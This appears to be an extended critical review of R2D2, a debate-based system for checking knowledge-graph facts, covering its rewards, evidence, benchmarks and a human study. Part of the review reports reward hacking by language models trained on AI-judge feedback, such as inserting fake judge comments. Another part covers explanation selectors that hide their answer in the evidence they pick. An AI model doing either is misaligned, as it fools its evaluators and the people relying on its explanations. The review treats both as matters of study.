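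| Opposing path alone | (−5, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Both paths | (−2, 1) | (0, 1) | −1 | 0.27 |

The supporting agent earns 2, the value of its path alone. But when the judge already has the opposing path, adding the supporting path lowers the result from 0 to −1. Training therefore rewards the agent for citing a path when citing nothing would have been better for its side.

The opposing agent, conversely, earns no reward for a path that moved the result from +2 to −1 and probably decided the debate. A weaker path such as (0, 0.5) would have earned 0.5 despite moving the result only from +2 to +1.5, so training would favor it over the more effective path.

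The example would still work if f produced only positive numbers, because suitable weights in W could turn them into the same values before the ReLU. But it does depend on the paths interacting. If every number that enters the ReLU is positive, both for the single paths and for their sum, the ReLU changes nothing and the result is the sum of the separate path scores. Each agent's reward then equals its own contribution to the verdict. An agent that maximizes this reward also does the best it can in a zero-sum debate over the final result, because the rest of the result depends on paths it does not control.

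How much the mismatch matters therefore depends on how strongly paths interact in the trained judge. One could measure the interaction by adding the six path scores in each test debate and comparing the sum with the judge's output before the sigmoid. Hildebrandt and colleagues do not report this comparison.

### Removing one side

To test whether the agents learn to argue for their assigned sides, the researchers trained R2D2 on FB15k-237 with both agents as usual, then ignored one agent's paths at test time and counted how many triples the judge classified as true. The number rose by 18.8% with only the supporting agent's paths and fell by 70.2% with only the opposing agent's paths.

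This is good evidence that the paths influence the judge and that the two agents cite different kinds of path. A judge that relied only on the query's relation and object would have given similar verdicts in both conditions. Hildebrandt and colleagues conclude that the debate dynamics work as intended, which is true in the narrow sense that each agent pulls the judge toward its own side.

The test does not show that an opponent makes the verdicts more accurate, because the paper gives only the number of positive verdicts, not how many were correct. That number does limit how accurate the judge could be with only the opposing agent's paths. For example, if half of 1,000 test triples are true and the judge calls 500 true with both agents' paths, it would call 149 true with only the opposing agent's. Even if all 149 were correct, it would miss 351 true triples, so its accuracy could be at most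 65%.

The assumption of 500 makes little difference. With both agents, R2D2 is 75.1% accurate on this graph, so the judge can call at most 749 of the 1,000 triples true. Even from 749, a 70.2% fall would leave only 223 triples called true, and accuracy could be at most 72%. Removing the supporting agent's paths must therefore have made the judge less accurate, if the test used the same balanced set of triples.

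The same conclusion doesn't follow for the opposing agent. Without its paths, the judge in the first example would call 594 triples true. If those included all 500 true triples, the judge's accuracy would be 91%, the highest possible, but it could also be far lower than it was with the paths. The opposing agent may correct many of the judge's mistakes, or it may make the judge reject as many true triples as false ones.

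Leaving out an agent removes its point of view, but it also gives the judge only three paths when it was trained on six. A smaller sum tends to give a score closer to 0.5, and the threshold for calling a triple true was chosen for full debates. Some of the 70.2% could therefore come from having fewer paths. Replacing the missing agent's paths with three random ones would have kept the number of paths at six.

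### Does opposition improve the judge?

Hildebrandt and colleagues argue that gathering evidence for both positions amounts to "adversarial feature generation" and makes the judge robust to contradictory evidence and corrupted data. This is plausible because an agent that must defend false claims will look for the most misleading paths in the graph. The judge then learns from these paths together with the correct labels, so it gets more practice with misleading paths than a judge trained only on typical ones. But they did not test robustness directly, for example by adding false edges to the graph and measuring how much accuracy drops.

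The closest experiment to the missing comparison used hospital data. In *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, Sukovic and Radanovic (2024) had agents argue over which of two treatments was better for a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Each patient's record had 44 features, such as heart rate and age, and the judge saw six of them. The researchers counted the doctor's choice of treatment as the right answer. When the six features were selected at random, the judge picked the doctor's treatment 65% of the time.

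Some agents learned in a zero-sum debate, in which each could see the features already shown and could not repeat them. An "isolated" agent instead learned alone to find the features that best supported a given treatment. When any of these agents chose all six features in favor of the doctor's treatment, the judge's accuracy rose to nearly 90%. This result is weak evidence about debate, because the agents were always told to support the right treatment.

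The difference appeared when Sukovic and Radanovic trained a new opponent against each agent to persuade the judge of the other treatment. Each side showed three features. The opponent brought the judge's accuracy down to 38%, worse than guessing, when it faced the isolated agent, but accuracy stayed at about 85% with the agents trained in debate. Having to show all its features first doesn't seem to explain the isolated agent's low result, because it did even worse when the two sides took turns, although it had not trained for that version.

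R2D2's agents are more like the isolated agent, because they earn rewards only for their own evidence and never see what the other side cites. Their paths may therefore be persuasive in an ordinary R2D2 debate but easy for an opponent trained against them to defeat. The comparison is imperfect because Sukovic and Radanovic trained their judge beforehand on random evidence and then left it unchanged, whereas R2D2's judge keeps learning from the agents' paths. That may protect it from some tricks that would fool a fixed judge.

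An agent that learns from a judge's scores may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) documents this in language models trained on feedback from an AI judge. When a model trained without an opponent, its reward kept rising while its accuracy declined. It learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed, and insert fake comments from the judge. With an opponent in training, accuracy stayed at its peak. R2D2's agents can't write false comments, because they can only choose edges in the graph, but they could still learn to favor nodes that the judge overrates. The experiment's design, which compared training with and without an opponent, applies most directly to R2D2. Hildebrandt and colleagues did not train a version of R2D2 with a single agent or try a judge that learned from random paths.

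These omissions matter more because of the paper's reason for freezing the agents at the start, which is that agents can provide useful features even when their paths don't support their assigned positions. This is plausible. If an agent is supposed to argue that Nelson Mandela was an actor and instead cites the fact that he was a lawyer, the judge still gets good evidence. But then R2D2's accuracy alone can't show that the debate is useful, since a judge might do nearly as well with facts about the subject that nobody selected to win an argument. The first phase of training comes close to testing this, because the judge learns from agents that haven't yet learned to argue. Comparing the judge's accuracy after enough training on those paths with the finished system's accuracy would show how much the trained agents add, but the paper reports accuracy only for the finished system.

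## How can a graph of true facts show that a claim is false?

An agent attacking a claim would ideally cite a denial of it, but knowledge graphs contain almost no denials. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) explains that the true negative statements about any subject are practically endless. Stephen Hawking, for example, studied at four institutions but not at thousands of others. A few graphs store some denials. Wikidata, which has over 100 million items, includes about 20,600 statements that a subject has none of something, such as that Angela Merkel has no children. R2D2's opposing agent has no such statements to cite, and the true facts it uses instead differ greatly in how strongly they count against a claim.

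### Impossible or merely unlikely

A graph can refute a claim when the relation allows only one value. A person has one place of birth, so the edge from Leonard Nimoy to Boston refutes the claim (Leonard Nimoy, born in, Tokyo), if the edge is correct. But the judge also needs to know whether one place contains another. *Unsupervised Discovery of Corroborative Paths for Fact Validation* (Syed, Röder and Ngonga Ngomo) shows an excerpt from DBpedia, a graph built from Wikipedia, that gives Barack Obama two birthplaces, Hawaii and Honolulu. Both are right because Honolulu is in Hawaii.

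Other relations allow several values. The survey by Hildebrandt and colleagues includes the false claim that "Person 7" was a national of the Austrian Empire. One path gives the person's nationality as England, and another gives it as South Africa. Someone with two nationalities could have a third, so neither path refutes the claim, but both make it less likely. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

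odds after = odds before × P(fact | claim true) / P(fact | claim false)

Another false claim in the survey is that "Person 2" is an engineer, and one path gives the person's profession as writer. Suppose that 2% of the engineers in the graph are also writers, compared with 10% of everyone else (these numbers are invented). The fact divides the odds of the claim by five, which lowers its probability from 50% to 17%, for example. A different profession can also make a claim more likely. If 12% of authors are also songwriters, compared with 4% of everyone else, learning that someone is a songwriter raises the probability that they are an author from 50% to 75%. A fact refutes a claim only if the two cannot both be true, which makes P(fact | claim true) zero.

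A fact can also refute a claim when combined with a rule. Many graphs have rules about types, such as that only people have spouses and that nothing is both a person and a city. Given these rules, the fact that Boston is a city refutes any claim that Boston has a spouse. In a less formal example from the survey, the claim is that "Person 9" is female, and one path includes an award for Best Male Country Vocal Performance. If only men can win the award, the claim is false. The path doesn't contain this rule. People already know it, but R2D2's judge has to learn it from examples, as a correlation with few exceptions.

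Some rules require comparing two facts. Kim and Choi (2020), in *Unsupervised Fact Checking by Counter-Weighted Positive and Negative Evidential Paths*, consider the claim that Ann Dunham is Obama's child. The claim is false because Dunham was born in 1942 and Obama in 1961, and a child can't be older than its parent. If the graph contained only these birth years for the two, R2D2's opposing agent could not make this argument, because all its paths start at Obama and none would lead to Dunham's birth year.

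Statistical patterns are usually the weakest counter-evidence. Person 2 shared an award nomination with the actor Alec Baldwin, which is unusual for an engineer, but no rule forbids it. The opposing agent used the same kind of evidence when it cited Richard Feynman's Russian ethnicity against his US nationality, but Feynman was American.

### When a missing edge counts as evidence

Under a strict open-world assumption, a missing edge doesn't show that a claim is false. Researchers often use a compromise called local completeness: if a graph lists at least one value of a relation for a subject, they assume that it lists them all. Under this assumption, if the graph lists only Boston as Nimoy's birthplace, any claim that he was born elsewhere is false. If it lists no spouse for him, his marriages remain unknown.

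Galárraga, Razniewski and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases*, tested this assumption on Wikidata and on YAGO, another large graph. Where logic or existing data could not settle whether a list was complete, they asked crowd workers to look for further values on up to four web pages, and kept only unanimous answers. Among subjects with at least one listed value, these shares had complete lists:

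| Relation | YAGO | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 100% | 100% |
| Citizenship | 97% | 95% |
| Spouse, including past ones | 84% | 88% |
| Place of study | 70% | 80% |
| Children | 36% | 15% |

The result for birthplaces is true by definition, because a person has only one. The assumption is very useful for citizenship, since only 2% of all the people in YAGO had a complete list of citizenships, but 97% of those with at least one listed did. For children, the assumption is wrong more often than right. If a graph lists only one of Obama's two daughters, local completeness implies that the other is not his child. The workers could have missed values that were not on their four pages, so some of these figures are probably too high.

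Local completeness also leaves many questions unanswered. Galárraga and colleagues cite a finding that 75% of people in Freebase had no listed nationality, and the assumption implies nothing about their nationalities.

Where it does apply, it allows negative statements to be inferred by comparing people. One method that Razniewski and colleagues describe looks for facts that are common among similar people but missing for the subject. For example, several physicists similar to Hawking won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The graph lists other awards for Hawking but not that one, so the method infers that he did not win it. In one evaluation, 81% of such inferences were correct.

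R2D2's agents cannot cite a missing edge, but the opposing agent can cite a listed value, such as English nationality, and the judge can learn from training how often that value occurs with the claimed one. This is more flexible than assuming local completeness for every relation, because the judge can treat a different birthplace as much stronger evidence against a claim than a different profession.

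### Methods that weigh paths for and against a claim

Several earlier fact-checking methods looked only for support. *Finding Streams in Knowledge Graphs to Support Fact Checking* introduced one of them, Knowledge Stream, in 2017. *Finding Streams in Knowledge Graphs to Support Fact Checking* (2017) treats knowledge as a fluid and measures how much of it can flow from the subject to the object along the paths between them. COPAAL, the method of Syed and colleagues, measures how much more often than chance a type of path connects the same pairs of entities as the relation in the claim. It combines the scores of the paths it finds, ζ₁, ζ₂ and so on, as follows:

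score = 1 − (1 − ζ₁)(1 − ζ₂)…

Two paths with scores of 0.6 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Another path with a positive score can only raise the total. With either method, a claim looks false when the graph has little to support it, so a true claim about a poorly documented person can look false.

*Discriminative Predicate Path Mining for Fact Checking in Knowledge Graphs* (Shi and Weninger, 2015) introduced PredPath, a method that also learns which paths count against a claim. To check whether Chicago is the capital of Illinois, PredPath collects some pairs of cities and states that have a "capital of" edge and some that do not. It finds the types of path that connect each pair and keeps those that best separate the two groups. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then gives each type a positive or negative weight. The most informative type runs from a city to an agency with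 its headquarters there, then to the state where that agency has jurisdiction.

Kim and Choi's method learns separate rules for and against a claim. One of its negative rules is that someone with one nationality does not have a different one. Since this rule has exceptions, the method gives each rule a strength between 0 and 1, depending on how many examples it gets right and how many counterexamples it wrongly covers. The counterexamples matter. In Kim and Choi's data, 76% of true parent-child pairs shared a nationality, but so did 46% of false pairs, so a shared nationality is weak evidence of parenthood. The claim's score depends on the strongest rule on each side:

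score = (1 + strength of supporting rule − strength of opposing rule) / 2

A supporting rule of strength 0.8 and an opposing rule of strength 0.3 give a score of 0.75.

Kim and Choi also tested each kind of evidence alone. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over three datasets, supporting evidence alone reached 0.814, opposing evidence alone 0.566, and both together 0.818. Adding opposing evidence to supporting evidence raised the average by only 0.004, though Kim and Choi conclude that the two kinds complement each other. One reason for the small gain may be that their method replaces the strength of the opposing rule with a constant whenever it finds support for a claim, so differences in opposing evidence matter only for claims without support. The experiment doesn't show how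 much opposing evidence could add if the method always used it.

R2D2's opposing agent has more freedom than these methods because its paths do not have to connect the subject to the object. However, the judge then has to decide whether those paths are relevant to the claim.

### Where the false examples come from

R2D2 learns what counts against a claim from corrupted triples. Hildebrandt and colleagues made one for each true triple by replacing its object with another object that appears with the same relation elsewhere in the graph. They used only corrupted triples that were absent from the graph.

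This procedure can label a true fact as false. Razniewski and colleagues use an example graph that lists Marie Curie as a citizen of Poland but leaves out her Russian and French citizenships. If the procedure replaced Poland with France, it would find no such triple in the graph and label Curie's French citizenship false. A judge trained on that label would learn to reject a true claim, and a judge tested on it would be marked wrong for accepting the claim.

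Hildebrandt and colleagues do not report how often true triples were labelled false. Kim and Choi checked two other fact-checking datasets and found that at least 4% of the statements labelled false were already in DBpedia. The share that is true could be higher, because DBpedia is incomplete. If 4% of R2D2's false test triples were true, a perfect judge would score 98%, since half of the test triples are supposed to be false. Mislabelling on that scale would explain only a small part of R2D2's errors.

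A supposedly false example is more likely to be true when the replacement is closely connected to the subject. RuDiK, a system that learns negative rules, chooses replacements that already have an edge to the subject. When Kim and Choi examined its false examples for the relation "relatives", at least 47.5% were true. Their own method requires the replacement to be at least two steps away from the subject. For example, it replaces Clint Eastwood's daughter Alison with the actor Laura Linney. This makes the labels more likely to be correct, but it also excludes some of the most convincing false claims.

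Hildebrandt and colleagues required replacements to fit the relation because a simple type check can reject the others. A completely random replacement might produce (Leonard Nimoy, born in, actor). A judge could reject this triple without any evidence about Nimoy, because "actor" is never a birthplace. Tokyo is a possible birthplace, so the judge needs evidence about Nimoy to reject it. But the requirement gives the opposing agent little practice at pointing out type violations.

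False claims can be even harder to detect if they are plausible for the subject. Shi and Weninger tested PredPath on two sets of false claims about US state capitals. One set matched real capitals with the wrong states, and PredPath reached an AUC of 0.999. The other paired each state with its most populous cities, and PredPath's AUC fell to 0.920. The AUC of a method that scores pairs by their shared neighbours fell from 0.962 to 0.387, because a state's largest city often has more connections to the state than its capital does. R2D2's corrupted triples are more like the mismatched capitals, because their objects have the right type but aren't chosen to be plausible for the subject. R2D2 might therefore do worse on the mistakes that people and programs actually make.

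The test is probably harder on the opposing agent than ordinary use would be. Each false test triple is a corruption of a true test triple, and Hildebrandt and colleagues kept the true ones out of the graph. Suppose (Leonard Nimoy, born in, Boston) is a test triple and (Leonard Nimoy, born in, Tokyo) is its corruption. If the agents search the same graph at test time, it contains no birthplace for Nimoy, so the opposing agent cannot cite the fact that would refute the claim. The debate about Person 9 fits this explanation, since two of its paths include awards for men but none includes the person's gender. If a user asked about Tokyo while Boston was still in the graph, the opposing agent would have a much easier job.

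### When an agent finds nothing useful

Knowledge hidden in the judge's embeddings may explain why some arguments make no intuitive sense. Hildebrandt and colleagues also conjecture that agents often have difficulty finding meaningful evidence when they argue for the false position. This difficulty would affect the supporting agent when the claim is false and the opposing agent when it is true. The conjecture is plausible because a true claim may have no strong evidence against it anywhere in the graph.

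An agent on the right side may not find good evidence either. The survey includes the false claim that "Person 8" has Armenian ethnicity. The six paths involve the person's friendship with Michael Jackson (twice), a school, a prize for Best Kiss, a nomination for Worst Actor and a role in *Home Alone*. None of these is clearly relevant to ethnicity, so the opposing agent found nothing useful.

The judge still rejected the claim. It may have learned that few people in the graph are Armenian, or that true claims usually have better support. The second explanation fits the one-sided test, in which the judge classified far fewer triples as true when it didn't see the supporting agent's paths. If that explanation is correct, R2D2, like Knowledge Stream and COPAAL, can reject a claim without any real evidence against it, and can therefore reject true claims about people on whom the graph has little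 information.

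## How accurate is the judge, and can people judge from the same paths?

On FB15k-237, R2D2 classified 75.1% of the test triples correctly. Half of the triples were true, so guessing would get 50%. Hildebrandt and colleagues compared R2D2 with five embedding models, including TransE and DistMult, and with R2D2+, the version of R2D2 that takes its embeddings from TransE. They repeated the comparison on WN18RR, a graph of relations between English words. AUC is again the probability that a random true triple scores higher than a random false one.

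| Method | FB15k-237 accuracy | FB15k-237 AUC | WN18RR accuracy | WN18RR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransR | 61.2% | 0.651 | 72.1% | 0.792 |
| TransE | 67.3% | 0.736 | 69.0% | 0.732 |
| SimplE | 70.3% | 0.756 | 72.2% | 0.742 |
| ComplEx | 73.8% | 0.796 | 80.2% | 0.860 |
| DistMult | 73.9% | 0.803 | 80.4% | 0.872 |
| R2D2 | 75.1% | 0.848 | 72.6% | 0.808 |
| R2D2+ | 76.4% | 0.857 | 80.4% | 0.893 |

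R2D2 beats DistMult on FB15k-237 by 1.2 percentage points, or about 490 of the 40,932 test triples. That difference is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of triples. But training the same network twice usually gives slightly different results, and the paper reports only one figure for each method, so the lead might shrink or grow in a second run.

On WN18RR, where the agents have few edges to cite, R2D2 did almost eight points worse than DistMult and ComplEx. R2D2+ tied with DistMult on accuracy and beat all the baselines on AUC. In their conclusion, Hildebrandt and colleagues write that R2D2 outperformed all baselines on every metric on both graphs, but this is true only on FB15k-237.

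The embedding models may also be better than the table suggests. Hildebrandt and colleagues describe a single threshold for each method. This suits R2D2's judge, which learns to output a probability for any relation. TransE is trained only to compare a triple with a corrupted version that has the same relation, so its scores for different relations need not be on the same scale. A distance of 1 might be typical of true triples about nationality and of false ones about marriage. *CoDEx* (2020), a set of test graphs built from Wikidata, avoids this problem by using a separate threshold for each relation. It also reports that the ranking performance of every embedding model varied by more than 30 percentage points depending on how the researchers trained it. Hildebrandt and colleagues did a much narrower search, tuning the embedding size and one other setting for each baseline.

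A tie would still have met their goal of matching the accuracy of embedding models while giving readable reasons. The results support a claim of matching accuracy on FB15k-237, but on WN18RR they support it only for R2D2+, which relies on embeddings that a user can't read.

In the workshop paper, Hildebrandt and colleagues reported a higher accuracy of 82.4% for an earlier version of the system, but they tested it on only five relations of FB15k-237: gender, profession, nationality, ethnicity and religion. They gave no other method's score, and a judge can do well on gender with very little evidence. According to *CoDEx*, 78% of the gender triples in FB15k-237 have "male" as their object. If the graph lists only two genders, every false triple calls a man female or a woman male. A judge that accepts every "male" claim and rejects every "female" claim would then score 78% without reading any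 paths, because it would be right about all the men and wrong about all the women.

### Ranking candidates

Ranking requires debates over the correct object and every plausible alternative, so Hildebrandt and colleagues tested it on only a few relations. From FB15k-237 they chose profession, nationality, ethnicity and religion. On Hetionet, a biomedical graph with 2.25 million triples, the tasks were to link genes to diseases and drugs to the diseases they treat.

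The main measure is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the correct object's rank. A correct object scores 1 in first place, 0.5 in second and 0.1 in tenth. The table also gives the share of tests in which the correct object came first or in the top ten.

| Method | FB15k-237 MRR | First | Top ten | Hetionet MRR | First | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best embedding model | 0.543 | 39.1% | 81.6% | 0.177 | 9.1% | 35.4% |
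| MINERVA | 0.580 | 44.8% | 85.7% | 0.174 | 9.7% | 36.4% |
| R2D2 | 0.589 | 45.9% | 85.3% | 0.206 | 9.0% | 45.5% |

R2D2 and MINERVA performed nearly equally on FB15k-237. On Hetionet, R2D2 ranked the correct disease in the top ten much more often than MINERVA, but ranked it first slightly less often. MINERVA's agent isn't given the answer and has to reach it by following a path, and on Hetionet it worked best with paths of five steps. R2D2's agents needed only two steps because they are given the candidate to argue about. However, R2D2 had to run 100 debates per candidate.

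Lv, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?*, independently tested both systems on a graph of 176,524 Wikidata triples, without restricting the test to a few relations. MINERVA had the higher MRR, 0.426 against 0.416, but R2D2 again put the correct object in the top ten more often, in 60.8% of tests against 51.6%. AnyBURL, which searches the graph for logical rules, did better than either, with 70.4%. Its rules are also readable, so R2D2 was not the only alternative to a black box in 2021.

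### Why newer scores are hard to compare

Systems from 2025 and 2026 have much higher reported accuracy on graphs with the same names. But the graphs contain only true triples, so each research team makes its own false ones, and the score depends heavily on how they do it. *CoDEx* compares three ways of making false triples, using the same TransE model, graph and true triples. The model classified 98.6% of triples correctly when the false ones had objects drawn at random from the whole graph, 93.2% when objects common for the relation were more likely to be drawn, and 79.7% when the false triples were plausible.

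The highest recent score on FB15k-237 came from an easier test. Xu and Hu (2026), in *SASA*, reached 96.6% with a model that reads text descriptions of the entities. They made false triples by randomly replacing the subject, object or relation, so many of them make no sense. Their test set also appears to contain two false triples for every true one, because it is three times as large as the set of true test triples. If so, a system that rejected every triple would score 67%.

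Even the comparison with TransE in Xu and Hu's results looks doubtful. They report that TransE had an accuracy of 69.9%, that 71.2% of the triples it accepted were true, and that it accepted 67.8% of the true triples. On a test set with two false triples for every true one, the last two percentages would imply an accuracy of about 80%. The three figures fit a set with equal numbers of true and false triples much better, so they probably come from a different test.

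The test closest to R2D2's is in Ma, Ou and colleagues (2026), *Schema-Aware Planning with Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Knowledge Graph Triple Verification*. They made false triples by replacing the subject or object with another entity of the same type, and checked by hand that the results were false. Their system, SHARP, gives a language model tools for searching the graph, Wikipedia and the web. It averaged 87.1% on three balanced samples of 1,000 triples from FB15k-237. SHARP is probably more accurate than R2D2, which scored 75.1%, but the gap between their scores doesn't show by how much. DistMult scored 61.2% on these samples and 73.9% on R2D2's, which suggests that the two tests differ in difficulty.

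SHARP also has far more information than R2D2. Its language model, Qwen3-Max, scored 76.6% with no tools, using only what it had learned in training. It scored 75.7% with only the graph tools and 78.4% with only Wikipedia and the web. The graph therefore helped in combination with text but did not improve the score by itself. R2D2's agents and judge scored 75.1% using only the graph.

Three other recent systems were tested on FB15k-237N, a smaller variant with 93 relations. *ReaLM* (2025) reports 81.4%, *RADAR* (2026) 81.6%, and *Enhancing Large Language Model for Knowledge Graph Completion via Structure-Aware Alignment-Tuning* (2025) 82.7%. On WN18RR, *RADAR* reports 95.3%, compared with 80.4% for R2D2+. These two scores can't be safely compared, because TransE scored 88.4% in *RADAR*'s tests but only 69.0% in Hildebrandt and colleagues' tests. That 19-point difference must come from the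 false triples or from how TransE was trained.

### Ten statements and 44 people

Hildebrandt and colleagues also tested whether people could judge claims from the same paths. Their online quiz presented ten claims from FB15k-237, each with the six paths from one debate. They hid the subject's name, shuffled the paths, and didn't show which agent had cited each one. Respondents decided whether each claim was true and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. The researchers asked them not to look anything up and warned them that some of the facts would be useless.

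Of the 109 people invited, 44 responded according to the paper and 45 according to the supplement. They gave the right answer 81.8% of the time. Five of the ten claims were true and five were false, so guessing would again get 50%. Respondents were right 89% of the time when they were "rather certain" or "absolutely certain", and 68.4% of the time otherwise. These figures imply that they were confident about roughly two thirds of their answers. Since confident answers were more often right, a person's confidence could help them decide when a claim needs further checking.

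By majority vote, the respondents classified nine of the ten claims correctly. R2D2's judge also classified nine correctly and got the same claim wrong. Hildebrandt and colleagues conclude that the judge "is aligned with human intuition", but the evidence for this is thin, because if the judge and the majority had each got one claim wrong at random, there would be a one in ten chance of it being the same claim.

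There were also only ten claims. Even if they were a fair sample, nine correct answers would be compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. Adding respondents would not help much, because they would all judge the same ten debates.

### When a rival fact misleads

People and the judge can both get the same claim wrong when the most relevant paths name a different religion or nationality from the one in the claim, as happened in three of the debates.

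The claim that Person 5 was a Calvinist was false. One path gave the person's religion as Catholicism, and the other five were about film roles and marriage. The claim that Person 7 was a national of the Austrian Empire was also false. Person 7's listed nationalities were England and South Africa.

One claim was that Person 6 was a Methodist. One path gave the person's religion as the Church of England, and no path mentioned Methodism. The judge and most respondents rejected the claim, but it was true. Person 6 was Margaret Thatcher, who belonged to both churches at different times.

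The debates about Person 5 and Person 6 contain the same kind of evidence. Each has one path that names another Christian church and none that supports the claim. Someone who reasoned consistently from the paths would give the same answer both times and get one of them wrong. The quiz had warned respondents that a person can have several religions or nationalities, but this didn't help them work out which people do. So the majority did not misunderstand the evidence when they got Thatcher wrong. The graph recorded her Methodism, but the researchers had removed that triple because they were testing it.

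This case also helps show what the claim about human intuition means, since the judge and the respondents both seem to have treated a rival religion as evidence against the statement being judged. That rule usually works, but it will fail for anyone who has changed religion, and a second person who sees the same six paths won't catch the error.

### What the survey leaves open

The survey had no comparison group, such as respondents who saw the claims alone, six random facts about the person, or six facts from only one of the agents. Without one, the 81.8% can't be credited to the debate. Random facts might have done well on some claims. For example, one claim was that Person 1 is female, and five of the paths mention award nominations, three of them for Best Actress, Best Female Lead or Outstanding Lead Actress. A random selection of facts about someone with that many nominations would probably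 have included one.

Some of the people were recognizable even with their names hidden. Person 8 was a friend of Michael Jackson and appeared in *Home Alone*, which is enough for many readers to recognize Macaulay Culkin. Person 6 was a scientist and a UK prime minister, and was influenced by the economist Friedrich Hayek. A respondent who recognized someone could answer partly from memory. Respondents were not asked about this, so it is unclear how often it happened.

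Celebrities are also an easy subject for people. The claim that Person 4 was Austrian rests mainly on the person's birth in Vienna, but no path includes the fact that Vienna is in Austria, so respondents supplied it themselves. Few of them could have done the same for a path about a gene and a disease in Hetionet, where Hildebrandt and colleagues see the most practical use for the system. They planned a larger, controlled study that would include other methods for comparison.

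Despite these limits, the R2D2 survey used a better question than many later evaluations, because people had to give an answer that could be checked. *KGExplainer* (2024), for instance, reports that people chose its explanations as the best of four in 65 of 78 cases. Those respondents already knew which link the model had predicted and were choosing the best explanation of it. People can prefer an explanation that doesn't help them notice that the prediction is wrong.

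### Do the paths explain the verdict?

Hildebrandt and colleagues argue that R2D2 is more interpretable than its rivals because the judge bases its decision solely on the agents' paths. The survey can't confirm that the paths are a faithful explanation, meaning one that reflects what actually produced the decision. People can often reach the right answer from the paths, but they might do so for different reasons from the judge's. For example, most respondents rejected the claim that Person 8 was Armenian, probably because no path supported it, while the judge may have learned that the claim is rarely true of anyone.

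The argument has some force because an edge that no agent cites cannot affect the judge's view of the subject, apart from the possible leak through self-loops. When Hildebrandt and colleagues removed one agent's paths, many verdicts also changed. Embedding models offer nothing comparable. But knowing which paths went into a decision does not reveal how the judge used them, as the false claim that Nelson Mandela was an actor shows.

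Hildebrandt and colleagues read the path from Mandela through Naomi Campbell to Leonardo DiCaprio as support for the claim that Mandela was an actor, because the judge's embeddings may mark both Campbell and DiCaprio as actors. But the judge could equally have learned to count friendship paths against such a claim. For a real actor, the supporting agent can usually cite a film role. If it cites a friendship mostly when it has nothing better, friendship paths will appear mostly in debates over false claims. A user who sees only the path can't tell which way the judge counted it.

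Displaying the path scores that R2D2 uses as rewards would help, because each score's sign shows whether the judge counts that path for or against the claim. People could at least see when a path counted against the side that cited it. The scores can still mislead when paths interact. A more direct check is to delete each path in turn and recompute the verdict, which takes only six extra calculations because the judge adds the paths together. Hildebrandt and colleagues report neither check for individual debates.

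The second steps are another reason for doubt. In more than a third of the survey's 60 paths, the second step only names someone or something else with the same property. For example, after learning that Person 2 is a writer, the reader learns that Rutger Hauer is a writer too, which adds nothing about Person 2. Hildebrandt and colleagues suggest that the judge may ignore later steps, but in their own tuning, two-step paths worked better than one-step paths on every graph, which is some evidence against this. If the second steps do improve accuracy, the judge is getting something from them that readers are not. For instance, the embedding of Rutger Hauer may contain useful information about the writers in this graph.

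R2D2+, which replaces R2D2's embeddings with TransE's, shows how much such hidden information could matter. The change raised accuracy on WN18RR from 72.6% to 80.4%, while the user still saw six short paths per debate. Some of the gain may come from the agents choosing better paths, since they use the new embeddings too. The rest comes from knowledge the judge has but the user doesn't. On FB15k-237 the gain was only 1.3 points, but R2D2's own embeddings were trained on many more triples there.

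### Can the choice of evidence carry a hidden message?

Researchers have studied a similar problem in systems that classify text in two stages. One network, the selector, picks out a few words, and a second, the predictor, classifies the text from those words alone. The selected words look like an explanation, but the selector processes the whole text and can encode its own answer in its choice of words. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) gives the example of a selector that picks the first word if its answer is "positive" and the first two words if its answer is "negative". The predictor can then be right every time, although the words explain nothing. According to *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), a selector can encode the answer in its choice of a single feature.

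The selected words can also look reasonable and still mislead. In an example from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), the selector classifies a text as negative because it contains the word "Iran", but selects the word "disappointed" to pass on. A reader who sees "disappointed" would approve of the decision without learning that it was based on prejudice.

This can happen without the networks planning anything. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a predictor on fragments of beer reviews, about 10% of the text, that a selector had picked at random. It learned to classify its training reviews with about 95% accuracy. A predictor trained on full reviews was only about 58% accurate on the same text, so the fragments contained little real information about the reviewers' opinions. The first predictor had learned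 accidental patterns in the selection, and it did badly on new reviews. The paper also shows a case where the selector picked only a full stop from a positive review, and the predictor correctly classified the review as positive.

R2D2 has the same two stages, in which agents select paths and a judge predicts whether the triple is true. Each agent's network takes the embeddings of the subject, relation and object as input. DistMult needs only these embeddings to estimate whether a triple is true, so an agent could compute a similar estimate, which could then influence the path it selects.

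However, R2D2's rewards make deliberate signaling much less likely than in the text systems. In those systems, the selector and the predictor both do better when the prediction is correct, so a secret code benefits both. R2D2's supporting agent would use any code for "this claim is true" even when the claim is false, and the judge would learn to discount it like any other misleading path. Hildebrandt and colleagues do not mention this advantage of assigning each agent a side.

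Giving the agents opposed rewards doesn't remove accidental signals. The agents find different paths for true and false claims because the graph contains different evidence about them, and the judge can use any regularity in those paths. The friendship path in the Mandela debate may be such a signal. It could help the judge reach the right verdict, but a reader who takes the path at face value would misunderstand why.

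### How reasonable are the paths?

Lv and colleagues measured path quality on a larger scale by having annotators rate over 100,000 paths as reasonable (1 point), partly reasonable (0.5) or unreasonable (0) grounds for a given triple. They averaged the ratings for each sequence of relations and used the averages to score nine systems. A typical bad path correctly concluded that the actor Chuck Connors died of natural causes, but it was based on the city where he was born and died. The path reflects how common natural deaths are and gives no specific evidence about his.

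When R2D2's paths connected the subject to the correct object, they scored 31.5 out of 100 on average. MINERVA's scored 28.1 and AnyBURL's 38.4, while always choosing the best available path would have scored 63.4. R2D2's paths were about as reasonable as those of similar systems, but all three systems scored well below the best paths in the graph.

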